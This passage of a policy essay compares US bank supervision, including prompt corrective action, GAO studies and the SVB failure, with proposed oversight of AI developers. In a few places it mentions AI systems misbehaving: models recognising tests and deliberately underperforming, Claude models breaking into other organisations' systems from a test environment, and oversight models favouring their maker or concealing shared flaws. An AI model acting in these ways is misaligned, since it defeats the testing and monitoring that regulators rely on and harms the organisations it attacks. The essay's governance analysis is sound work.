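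Congress passed prompt corrective action that December but tied the mandatory measures to a bank's capital, not to unsafe practices. A bank that lends recklessly while reporting healthy profits therefore does not trigger them.

### How prompt corrective action works

The statute sorts banks into five categories (U.S. Code, *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*). The thresholds shown here for national banks are from the OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), as they stood in June 2026. The first three ratios compare capital with risk-weighted assets. Each uses a narrower definition of capital than the one before, and the narrowest covers mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. The leverage ratio does not weight assets by risk.

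| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
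| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

Missing one ratio is enough to put a bank in a lower category. A bank with 9% total capital but a leverage ratio of 3.5% is undercapitalised. The measures then build up as capital falls:

1. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised.
2. An undercapitalised bank must normally submit a plan to restore its capital within 45 days, and the agency has about 60 days to accept or reject it. Until the agency accepts a plan, the bank may not increase its total assets. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets.
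3. If the bank is significantly undercapitalised, the agency must choose at least one measure from a list that includes replacing managers and shrinking the bank. It must make the bank sell new shares or merge, and limit the interest it pays on deposits, unless it determines that these steps would not help. Senior executives need the agency's approval for any bonus.
4. If the bank is critically undercapitalised, the agency must put it into receivership, or in some cases a conservatorship, within 90 days.

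The limits on growth and deposit rates make it harder for a failing bank to gamble for resurrection, as the thrifts did.

The agency can meet the 90-day deadline with some other action if the FDIC agrees and the agency documents why that action would work better. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the agency makes a new one. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so, the agency must appoint a receiver. For a bank that became critically undercapitalised on 4 January, the first deadline would be 4 April and the final test would cover October to December. A bank that is still critically undercapitalised in that quarter can avoid receivership only if it is solvent, is keeping to its plan, has sustainable earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify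 that they do not expect it to fail.

### What happened after 2007

The financial crisis was the first severe test of these rules. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still short of capital or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the insurance fund. Only 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without first falling below a capital threshold.

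All 270 failures cost the fund money, although the law was meant to keep such losses as small as possible. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% at the 25 banks that had never crossed a threshold. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that losses were one to three percentage points lower where the law had applied, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

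This comparison probably understates the law's value, because it leaves out banks that raised capital in time to avoid the thresholds. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds. Regulators also said the law helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait, and that the 90 days gave the FDIC time to find buyers, which raised the bids.

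More than 90% of the failed banks in GAO's study had crossed a capital threshold, yet Correia and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 faced prompt corrective action first. The figures differ because Correia and colleagues counted published enforcement actions, while GAO counted banks whose capital had fallen below a threshold. Once a bank crosses the threshold, limits on dividends and growth apply without an order. At most failing banks, these automatic limits therefore took effect, but the agency never published an order under the law.

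### Why the trigger came late

A bank's capital falls only after borrowers miss payments and the bank eventually records a loss. Nearly half the failures in GAO's study came after the bank had spent two quarters or less below the threshold. Of the 270 banks, 40% skipped the first stage and were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when the law first applied to them.

Banks also record losses late. If a bank's accounts were accurate, closing it with equity of 2% of assets should cost the insurer almost nothing. Yet the fund typically lost more than a quarter of a failed bank's assets. That loss partly reflects the cost of selling failed banks in a crisis, but its size suggests that many assets were worth much less than the banks had reported. Correia and colleagues found that the ratio of equity to assets fell by about nine percentage points in a failing bank's last five years,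 and about four of those points came from corrections to figures the bank had already filed. So even a mandatory rule depends on strict examiners.

SVB never triggered the law, because its reported capital left out the losses on the bonds it was holding to maturity. If those losses had counted at the end of 2022, the bank would have had about $0.3 billion in equity against roughly $200 billion in assets, far below the 2% threshold. SVB would have triggered a rule based on market values, but so would banks with loyal depositors that could have safely held their bonds until they matured.

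Other warning signs appear before a bank's capital falls. GAO found that, of 252 failed banks, regulators had put 82.5% on a watch list within two years of failure. The median listing came 631 days before failure. Yet in a group of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced their first enforcement action in their last 180 days or never faced one. That share fell to about 22% among later failures. The finding that agencies took public action against most failing banks is therefore less reassuring, at least for the early part of the crisis.

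GAO also built a model that considered earnings, bad loans, liquid assets, unstable funding and concentrated lending as well as capital. Some banks later failed without crossing a threshold. Using figures from early 2008, the model estimated that these banks had an average 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, favours a simpler warning sign, the nonperforming asset coverage ratio, which depositors could also follow.

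An earlier trigger will cause more false alarms. If the 20% estimate is right, four out of five banks at that level would survive the year, so a rule that closed them would do great harm. It would be much easier to defend stopping them from growing until they had explained themselves. Automatic consequences should be milder and more reversible when the signal is less certain.

A joint review by the banking agencies' inspectors general, published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), concluded that regulators had applied the law appropriately but that the law's reliance on capital limited its effect. Of 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the law. Regulators have since raised some of the thresholds, but the 2% threshold is unchanged and capital is still the only automatic trigger.

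### Deadlines and written reasons

A legislature can also force a decision without dictating the outcome. In March 2024 GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating a written concern to an enforcement action often lacked measurable criteria, which may have contributed to the delays at SVB. The FDIC had told its examiners in August 2023 to consider escalating any concern that a bank had not corrected by the end of an examination cycle. Under that instruction, examiners would have had to consider escalating concerns at Signature Bank as early as 2019, but they could still have decided against it. The FDIC said it intended to replace "consider" with "require".

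GAO also asked Congress to consider mandatory triggers based on signs such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management. As of February 2026 Congress had not acted, and in August the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures. The Fed has also never finished a rule on early remediation that Congress ordered after the 2008 crisis, according to Banking Dive's account of a later GAO report. Fed officials said other rules serve much of the same purpose. An agency can be slow to adopt rules that would limit its own discretion.

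Suppose a rule had required the Federal Reserve to propose an enforcement action whenever a serious finding stayed open for 180 days. SVB received its first liquidity findings on 2 November 2021, so the deadline would have been 1 May 2022, more than three months before the downgrade and ten months before the draft agreement. But a deadline that runs from a written finding gives examiners a reason not to write one. The milder feedback that SVB's examiners gave about interest rates in 2020 and 2021 would not have triggered the deadline.

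Under an "act or explain" duty, officials may decline to act but must record why. Prompt corrective action contains several such duties, including one to document the reasons for keeping a critically undercapitalised bank open. The main benefit is that a superior who rejects an examiner's recommendation must sign a document that an inspector general may later read. This makes refusing riskier for the superior and gives the examiner a defence if the bank fails. With such a duty, SVB's examiners might have sent their superiors the agreement they dropped in 2021, and the superiors would have had to sign any refusal.

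Officials who must write down their reasons can learn to write the same safe paragraph every time. Standard wording would be harder to use if they had to name the evidence that would change their decision and set a date for checking it. GAO's evaluation measured losses and the timing of enforcement, so it does not show whether having to write down reasons changed anyone's mind.

### Three kinds of trigger for AI

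Without a capital ratio for AI, lawmakers would have to choose what sets off a mandatory response.

| Trigger | Example | When it works | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured capability | A model can carry out a cyberattack without help | Before release, if the test is good | Test weakly |
| A serious incident | AI agents break into another company's systems | After harm or a near miss | Don't look, or call it minor |
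| No proof of safety by a set date | The regulator has accepted no safety case after 45 days | Before release | Submit a long document with weak evidence |

A capability trigger is the closest equivalent to the capital ratio and has the same weakness near the threshold. For example, whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for faster research depended on a tiny difference. Unlike bank loans, some models can also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which complicates the measurement.

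An incident is harder to dispute once it is known. But an automatic penalty would discourage developers from doing what Anthropic did and searching their own records for incidents. A milder penalty for self-reported incidents would reduce this problem. California and New York set deadlines for incident reports, but neither state's law requires officials to restrict the model when they receive one.

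The third trigger has a precedent in banking. If an undercapitalised bank does not submit its plan on time, or the agency rejects the plan, the bank becomes subject to the rules for significantly undercapitalised banks. The agency doesn't have to prove that anything else has gone wrong.

### From a score to a restriction

Mehta's 2026 proposal for an early-warning system is modelled on the banking rules adopted after the 2008 crisis. It covers AI models that developers use internally. Developers' staff and outside testers would report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, which would pass each one to a specialist group, such as one for cyberattacks or loss of control. The group would already have agreed on its first steps. Separately, how tightly a developer must restrict each model would depend on the three scores for compute-at-risk, testing and robustness.

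Mehta works through an imaginary Model X, which about 400 researchers use as an internal agent. All the thresholds are illustrative.

1. **Compute-at-risk.** The developer trained the model with 3 × 10^26 computing operations. Its autonomy score is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, so the best estimate is 3.15 × 10^25. The developer disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the coordinator uses the upper ends of the ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. That gives 6.4 × 10^25, above the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25.
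2. **Testing.** Testers spent 1,680 hours on the model, but 1,200 of those hours came from the developer's own staff. After discounts for limited independence and access, only 588 count, and the top tier requires 1,000.
3. **Robustness.** The model scores 0.62 for behaving safely under pressure, and the minimum is 0.75.

The rules already specify the restrictions that these results trigger. The developer must isolate the agent from most of its network and stop it from writing to a system that feeds other products until an independent audit is complete. The developer may not give the agent more users or tools, and must arrange more outside testing before the coordinator reassesses the model.

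The limits are a suitable response to an uncertain signal. Model X is in the top tier only because of the uncertainty, so this may be a false alarm, but the developer can keep using the agent and get the limits lifted by disclosing more and testing further. A false alarm that halted the model completely would be much more damaging, and officials would be under more pressure to avoid it.

Developers could easily game the scores if they supplied them. Lowering the upper estimate of reach from 0.25 to 0.19 would reduce the result to about 4.8 × 10^25 and take Model X out of the top tier without any change to the model. Banks did something similar with default estimates. Mehta suggests using standard tables to assign scores, publishing the developer's figure beside the standard one, and conducting audits with penalties for misreporting.

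A less obvious problem is that autonomy is scored relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If a rival released a system twice as autonomous, Model X's score would halve and it would drop out of the top tier, despite being as dangerous as before. Mehta considers this moving scale an advantage, and proposes separate controls that tighten when the whole industry speeds up. But the coordinator would have discretion over those controls, and political pressure would be strongest there. A fixed scale for autonomy would be safer.

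The signal could also arrive late. Averages of past scores react slowly, so Mehta would measure them over weeks or a few quarters and have a failed danger test tighten the controls immediately. Even so, Model X was already in use when the coordinator scored it. Requiring a score before first use would prevent this, but it would delay every model, including harmless ones.

Who controls the measurement matters most, because it affects all the other problems. Bank examiners can make a bank correct its accounts, but Mehta's coordinator would start as a voluntary pilot and depend on what developers chose to disclose. Using the upper end of each range penalizes developers for withholding information, but only if the coordinator can tell that something is missing.

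### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's draft bill would have made officials prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before they could block a model. The opposite rule would keep a model off the market until its developer showed that it was safe enough.

The two rules differ most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the chance that a model could cause a catastrophe is between 1% and 10%. The developer can release the model if officials must show that harm is likely, but not if the developer must show that the risk is below 1%. Under the first rule, a developer has little reason to run a test that might produce evidence against it, while under the second it needs good tests to get permission.

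In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR thought the risk was probably low but found the evidence inadequate. Officials who had to prove danger could not have acted on that review, but if Anthropic had been required to prove safety, they could have used it to stop a model that was probably safe enough.

Reversing the burden also means that a slow AI regulator would hold back a model, whereas a bank carries on while its supervisors put off a decision. Developers would then need protection from delay, such as a deadline like the roughly 60 days that banking agencies have to judge a capital plan.

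The best argument against requiring developers to prove a frontier model safe is that nobody yet knows how to do it. If regulators applied this rule strictly, it would amount to a ban. They would more likely accept weaker evidence, and political pressure would shift to how weak it could be. Banking law has this problem too. An agency may accept a capital plan only if it rests on realistic assumptions and is likely to succeed, but the agency decides which assumptions are realistic.

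Congress limited the problem in prompt corrective action by shifting the burden of proof away from the regulator only after a bank's capital falls below a set level. If an agency orders a significantly undercapitalised bank to dismiss an executive, the executive can keep the job only by proving that staying would materially strengthen the bank's ability to rebuild its capital. At Credit Suisse, by contrast, FINMA had the burden of proof. An AI law could copy the American approach by leaving most models alone and giving a developer 45 days to make its safety case once a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability. That would spare harmless models, but someone other than the developer should run the test.

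## Who should oversee, and who should check the overseers

Even with mandatory triggers, officials must run the tests, judge the safety case and decide whether an incident was serious, and they can hesitate at each step. Some reforms try to change the overseer's incentives, and others make it easier for somebody else to notice when the overseer has done nothing.

### Money and terms of office

An agency has a reason to please firms if it depends on their fees and they can leave. Suppose an AI regulator needs $100 million a year and oversees five developers of equal size. Each pays $20 million, which is a fifth of the budget and a larger share than WaMu supplied at the OTS. The agency loses that income if a developer leaves. A law could fix the total and divide it among the developers that remain. If one left, the other four would each pay $25 million, so the agency would not lose income by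 being strict.

This removes a temptation, but the banking evidence gives little reason to expect more. The FDIC charged WaMu no supervisory fees and still agreed with its good rating until 2008. A guaranteed income also weakens the legislature's control over the agency. Legislatures can use the annual budget to bully an agency, but they can also use it to discipline one that wastes money or does nothing. A budget that lasts several years, with a public hearing before each renewal, would preserve some of the agency's independence and some of the legislature's control.

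A fixed term protects the head of an agency from dismissal over an unpopular decision. The Supreme Court weakened that protection in the United States in June 2026 by striking it down at the Federal Trade Commission, and Tarullo thinks the ruling quite likely covers the FDIC too. Fixed terms also have a drawback, which Kane identified. An official who knows when they will leave can postpone trouble until then. This should matter less in AI, because developers release new models so often that an official with a five-year term would probably still be in office when the consequences of a decision appeared.

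### Pay, rotation and later jobs

Higher pay should help an agency attract and keep people who understand the firms. Congress has let the banking agencies pay more than the ordinary federal scale since 1989, but the industry still pays far more. According to Tarullo, the FDIC attributed its weak supervision of Signature Bank partly to trouble staffing the team and to the team's lack of suitable experience. Better pay would have helped more there than at SVB, where examiners found many of the problems but did not escalate them.

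The pay gap between regulators and industry is wider in AI than in finance, but the agency would be small. Paying a hundred specialists $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, which is little for a government. The obstacle is political, because few legislators want to defend paying an official more than a minister.

Rotation moves examiners to a different firm every few years so that they do not adopt its outlook. It also reduces expertise, as it has at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to the Fed inspector general's evaluation *Opportunities Exist to Increase Employees' Willingness to Share Their Views* (2016), one New York team had four leaders between 2013 and 2015. Staff had to rebuild trust with each new leader, which made them less willing to speak up. Rotation can therefore make examiners less sympathetic to the bank but also more wary of their own managers.

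An AI agency could avoid much of this by assigning staff to a type of risk instead of a company. One group would examine every developer's safeguards against cyberattacks, and another would examine the risk of losing control of a model. Nobody would spend years inside a single firm, and each group would notice if one developer's precautions were worse than the others'.

Cooling-off periods are meant to keep examiners from going easy on banks that might hire them. US law already bars a senior examiner with continuing responsibility for a bank from working there for a year after leaving the agency. Some reformers want much longer bans that cover the whole industry. But the Federal Reserve OIG cited research suggesting that employees who believe they could find work elsewhere are less likely to censor themselves. A long ban limits where examiners can go, which makes them more dependent on their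 bosses. Fear of superiors explains supervisors' record at failed banks better than the hope of a job does.

A five-year ban would also put off many of the best candidates, because AI's labour market is small. A one-year ban on joining a company the official had assessed, with the agency paying a salary during that year, would be easier to accept. Officials should also have to step aside from a company's case as soon as they discuss a job there.

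### Bonuses for good outcomes

In 2012 the law professors Todd Henderson and Frederick Tung proposed paying bank examiners for performance. An examiner's bonus would depend on the market price of a bundle of the bank's shares and debt.

The debt matters because shareholders can gain from a gamble that is bad for everyone else. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of adding 12 to the value of the shares or taking 10 from the shares and 10 from the debt. On average, the shares gain 1 but the bundle loses 4, so an examiner with a stake in the bundle would want to stop the gamble.

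Tarullo has several objections to examiner bonuses. Market prices cannot reflect what investors do not know, and supervisors exist partly to find those things out. A bank may fail long after the examiner responsible has moved on. Even after the failure, reviewers often cannot tell whether an examiner missed a problem or a superior overruled the warning. An agency could deal with the delay by holding the bonus back for years, but the other objections are harder to answer. A bonus also leaves the examiner just as dependent on superiors for promotion.

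The idea fits AI even worse. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own neither shares nor debt in the developer, so the price would hardly reflect it. Delaying a popular model would immediately lower both the price and the official's bonus. Paying officials for a year without incidents would reward them for not looking for any. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare judging people by outcomes to judging surgeons by their death rates, which a surgeon can keep down by refusing the sickest patients. They would instead judge a decision by whether the people who made it disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing.

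### A second authority with a right to enter

If one agency is too close to a firm, another with its own access may notice problems the first one misses. The FDIC has this role for banks that other agencies supervise, and it has good reason to watch them because its insurance fund pays when they fail. WaMu showed that a backup supervisor is of little use if it needs the first agency's consent to examine a bank, or must first prove that the bank is in danger. In 2010 the agencies rewrote their agreement to give the FDIC wider access.

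The right to inspect without prior suspicion also seems to affect firms. Every interviewee at a lender subject to the US lending discrimination laws told Black and colleagues that a designated team monitored compliance. Companies outside those laws do not always have such a team. However, the inspections do not cover vendors that supply credit scores to lenders. The same gap could matter in AI. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems did so from a test environment that an outside evaluator ran. A right to inspect only the developer would not have covered that environment.

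A second authority does not help much if it thinks like the first, as the FDIC did when it shared the view of WaMu's primary regulator about the bank's loans. Two agencies can also each assume that the other will act. Giving more officials access to a developer's secrets also gives hackers more targets.

An AI supervisor's backup should have a different duty from the supervisor and answer to different politicians. If Congress creates a federal supervisor and overrides state rules, it could still leave New York's AI office the right to inspect developers and publish any disagreements with the federal supervisor. The office would not need the power to stop a model, so developers would still follow one set of rules.

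### Auditing the regulator

The economists James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine want a permanent body to judge financial regulators. In *Let's Make Financial Regulators Work For Us* (RealClearMarkets, 2012), they compare regulators to referees who favour the home team because the crowd is shouting at them, with the banks as the crowd. Howard Davies, who chaired Britain's FSA until 2003, recalls similar pressure in *Comments on Ross Levine's paper "The governance of financial regulation"*. He writes that whenever he appeared in Parliament as chairman, members attacked him for being too intrusive.

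Barth and his co-authors propose a body called the Sentinel, which could demand any information a regulator holds. It would have a guaranteed budget, long staggered terms for its leaders and salaries competitive with the industry's. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Who Will Regulate the Regulators* (2012), it would report every year to the president and Congress, and its senior staff could not work in finance for at least five years after leaving. It would have no power over banks or regulators except to question their decisions in public, and it would have no past approvals of its own to defend.

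*The Regulatory Path to Full Employment*, from the free-market advocacy group CEI, asks who would regulate the Sentinel. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the Sentinel could only publish, which limits the damage its mistakes could do. Davies has two better objections. Politicians are unlikely to fund a public body that they don't control and that is exempt from normal public pay scales. The Sentinel would also have to decide what is in the public interest, which people disagree about for political reasons. For example, many people once thought subprime mortgages served the public because they let poorer families buy homes.

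A legislature could partly meet the second objection by stating how much risk it will tolerate and how much evidence justifies action. The auditor could then check whether the regulator had followed that standard instead of having to invent one. Davies suggests a body funded by a charitable foundation, or internal audits that regulators must publish. He says the FSA's published audits on Northern Rock and the insurer Equitable Life embarrassed the agency and changed how it worked.

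Australia has tried a modest version. After a royal commission on misconduct in finance, the Australian Treasury (2020) explained that the country's two main financial regulators answered to many bodies but faced no consistent, independent expert review. The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority began work in July 2021. Kavanagh, in *Financial Regulatory Assessment Authority bill passed*, reports that it cannot make the regulators follow its advice or comment on particular enforcement cases. The limit on discussing cases protects the regulators' independence, but it also keeps the authority away from the cases that would show whether a regulator knew about a problem and failed to act.

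The authority, known as the FRAA, was supposed to report every two years. By 2023 the government wanted to change that to every five years, partly to reduce the burden on the regulators, according to ifa's *Maintain biennial reviews of regulators*. The FRAA says its next assessments are due by 30 June 2028 and the government must appoint a new panel before they start. Interest in watching regulators seems to fade after a scandal, much as interest in strict supervision does.

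American experience with GAO suggests the same. Congress took up GAO's call for mandatory triggers within months in 1991, just after the thrift crisis, but had still not acted on GAO's 2024 suggestions two years later. An auditor of AI regulators would need to report at least once a year, since many generations of models can appear in five years. Adding a few technical specialists to an existing audit office would be easier than creating a Sentinel, and the office would be harder to abolish.

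Another way to counter industry influence on supervisors is to give public-interest groups a formal role in oversight, with access to some confidential papers and a right to demand a written answer. Bank supervision offers little evidence on how well this works. The groups may also disagree with strict supervisors, as community groups did when they opposed higher capital requirements for home loans. AI has more outside experts who worry about the danger, but many depend on developers for access or on donors with a stake in those developers. A legislature could reduce this dependence by paying the groups' representatives itself and limiting their terms.

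### Room to disagree

Examiners who fear a rebuff need a way to raise concerns without risking their careers. After ProPublica's investigation of the New York Fed, Federal Reserve officials asked the inspector general in November 2014 to examine the problem, according to American Banker's *Watchdog Finds 'Significant Variability' in Oversight Between Fed Banks*.

The Federal Reserve OIG surveyed 1,029 people who supervised large financial institutions, and 737 replied. About 72% agreed that it was safe to speak up at their regional Reserve Bank, but 54% felt comfortable sharing their views with its management, and 43% with the officials who made the final decisions. Staff feared retaliation in their performance reviews, expected speaking up to change nothing, or thought they had to be completely sure first. They also had no formal way to tell the decision-makers that someone disagreed.

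Three Reserve Banks used a form for cases where an examiner thought a problem deserved a matter requiring attention and the examiner in charge disagreed. It recorded both views and the reason for the decision. San Francisco was one of the three, and its staff were also among the more comfortable speaking up. It later supervised SVB. Staff and leaders may have changed by then, but the case is a warning against expecting too much from a form. The inspector general also doubted that formal procedures would be enough unless managers asked for dissent and rewarded it.

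The Fed's committee for the largest banks, which now covers eight American banks, was a more ambitious attempt. Its members include senior supervisors from several Reserve Banks and officials from Washington who work on financial stability, monetary policy and research. Five smaller committees handle the daily work. Tarullo explains that staff can raise a worry informally, sometimes before mentioning it to the bank. A colleague who knows the bond market may take it further, and if nobody does, the person who raised it has lost little.

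Tarullo finds it hard to judge how well this has worked. People who took part in recent years told him that "a certain ossification had set in" even before the Fed began to cut back supervision. He suspects that such a complicated structure may produce its own lists of priorities that again leave no time for new dangers. He led the Fed's supervision during the committee's early years, so he has no obvious motive to disparage it. The 2016 survey is also discouraging, because the committee was already operating and many respondents worked on the banks it covered.

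Layers of approval can also cause delays. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) examined six findings from reviews that compared several large banks. For five of them, supervisors took several months to close the finding after the bank had sent evidence of a fix. Interviewees said that having three groups coordinate could cause such delays. The committee's programme did not cover these banks, but it has a similar structure.

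Tarullo's main reason for not extending the committee to other banks is cost, because doing so would require highly qualified staff for thousands of them. That objection hardly applies to five AI developers. A single committee could discuss all five every week. To keep the meetings from becoming routine, the chair could speak last and reserve part of each one for concerns that aren't on any list.

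### Publishing findings and reviewing failures

A 1989 law required US bank regulators to publish their enforcement orders, which they had been able to keep secret. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021) found that regulators then issued more orders and intervened sooner. The same law made other changes after the thrift crisis, which could explain part of this shift. But the paper also found that regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that publicity played a part.

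Publication made the orders longer, added more standard wording, and led regulators to rely more on signals that the public could already see. The last change is worrying because supervisors are most useful when they act on what nobody else can see. Tarullo expects that if agencies had to publish milder findings too, supervisors would say more to banks informally and write less down.

Delaying publication is a reasonable compromise. A bank's supervisor may need to wait years because a bad report could start a run, but an AI developer has no depositors. An AI regulator could publish most findings after about 90 days, or as soon as the developer had fixed the problem. It would have to wait longer to publish details that could help an attacker. It could disclose immediately that a finding exists, since that is rarely dangerous.

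The prospect of a compulsory review after a failure seems too remote to make most examiners stricter. Such reviews also do not reliably change an agency. Tarullo notes that the Fed's internal reviews after 2008 made many of the same criticisms as the reviews after SVB failed. The Fed did not formally adopt or publish the earlier reviews at the time.

AI regulators cannot wait for a catastrophe to learn from. A better rule would require outside reviews of every serious near miss and of a random sample of cases in which officials considered acting but decided not to. Reviewers would then see the warnings that officials were right to ignore as well as those they should have acted on. Officials would also face a real chance of review within a year, which is easier to take seriously than a disaster that may never come.

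### Software that raises the alarm

Of the reforms he considers, Tarullo has most hope for artificial intelligence, though he admits the idea is speculative. He proposes a system with three parts:

1. The agency builds its own AI model and gives it banks' financial data, confidential supervisory records and outside analysis. The model looks for anomalies and dangerous combinations.
2. Supervisors must investigate each concern the model flags. At first a flag would only put the matter on their agenda, without any presumption that the model was right.
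3. Supervisors record what they concluded, and their superiors record whether they approved, changed or rejected it.

The model in Tarullo's system would have no career to protect, so it would keep flagging subjects that the leadership disliked. The written record would work like an act-or-explain duty. One of the Fed's existing models had pointed to a possible liquidity problem at SVB, but nobody followed it up, and the public record does not explain why. Under Tarullo's system, somebody would have had to sign the decision not to follow it up.

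False alarms could defeat the scheme. If the model flags 500 concerns a year and five are serious, a supervisor who dismisses every one will be right 99% of the time. Supervisors would soon sign dismissals out of habit. An auditor could counter this by rechecking a random sample of dismissals and planting a few problems with known answers. Leaders could also quietly suppress alerts by raising the alert threshold, so the agency would have to record every change to it.

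An AI regulator that uses AI models for oversight has a further difficulty, because the most capable models come from the companies it oversees. A developer's model might rate its maker's work too favourably, even if nobody intended this. It might also have the flaw under investigation, and a model that has learned to hide bad behaviour is poorly suited to detecting the same behaviour in related models. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the company may be able to see what the regulator is asking about. The company could also change or withdraw the model.

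The regulator could reduce these risks by giving the same evidence to models from several rival developers and investigating where they disagree. It should also keep an open model on its own computers, even if that model is less capable. Rival developers may use similar training methods, so their models may make the same mistakes, and agreement between them would be weak reassurance. A better test is to check whether the models find problems planted in the evidence, and the regulator would have to repeat it for every new version.

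The Fed has accepted a similar dependence with fewer precautions. Under its October 2025 principles, supervisors generally rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem, unless they have rated those auditors unsatisfactory. An official told the Fed's inspector general that supervisors review the auditors' effectiveness roughly every three years. The inspector general advised the Fed to consider doing so more often.

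### A small agency and five developers

An agency's small size affects which reforms are worth adopting. In a team of six, a manager can easily guess who wrote an anonymous objection, so objections should go outside the agency, to the office that audits it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI companies, in which the public learns that a decision was challenged and who made the decision, but only the supervisor learns who objected. They also suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. For a regulator, a count of zero over several years would mean that nobody dares to object or that nobody listens.

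The record of rejected warnings should come first because it needs no new staff, technology or legislation. The fixed levy and the second right of entry do need legislation, and are best included in the law that creates the agency, before it has allies who would resist them. The weekly committee can begin once there are enough specialists to argue with one another.

Independence and accountability remain the hardest goals to reconcile. If ministers can overrule an agency in a particular case, the developer's allies will put pressure on it each time it tries to stop a model. But a mistaken ban could last for years if nobody can overrule the agency. The legislature could leave individual decisions to the agency but let developers appeal quickly to a court, and let the auditor appeal when the agency has refused to act. The auditor, having read the confidential file, could then speak for the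 people a lenient supervisor puts at risk.
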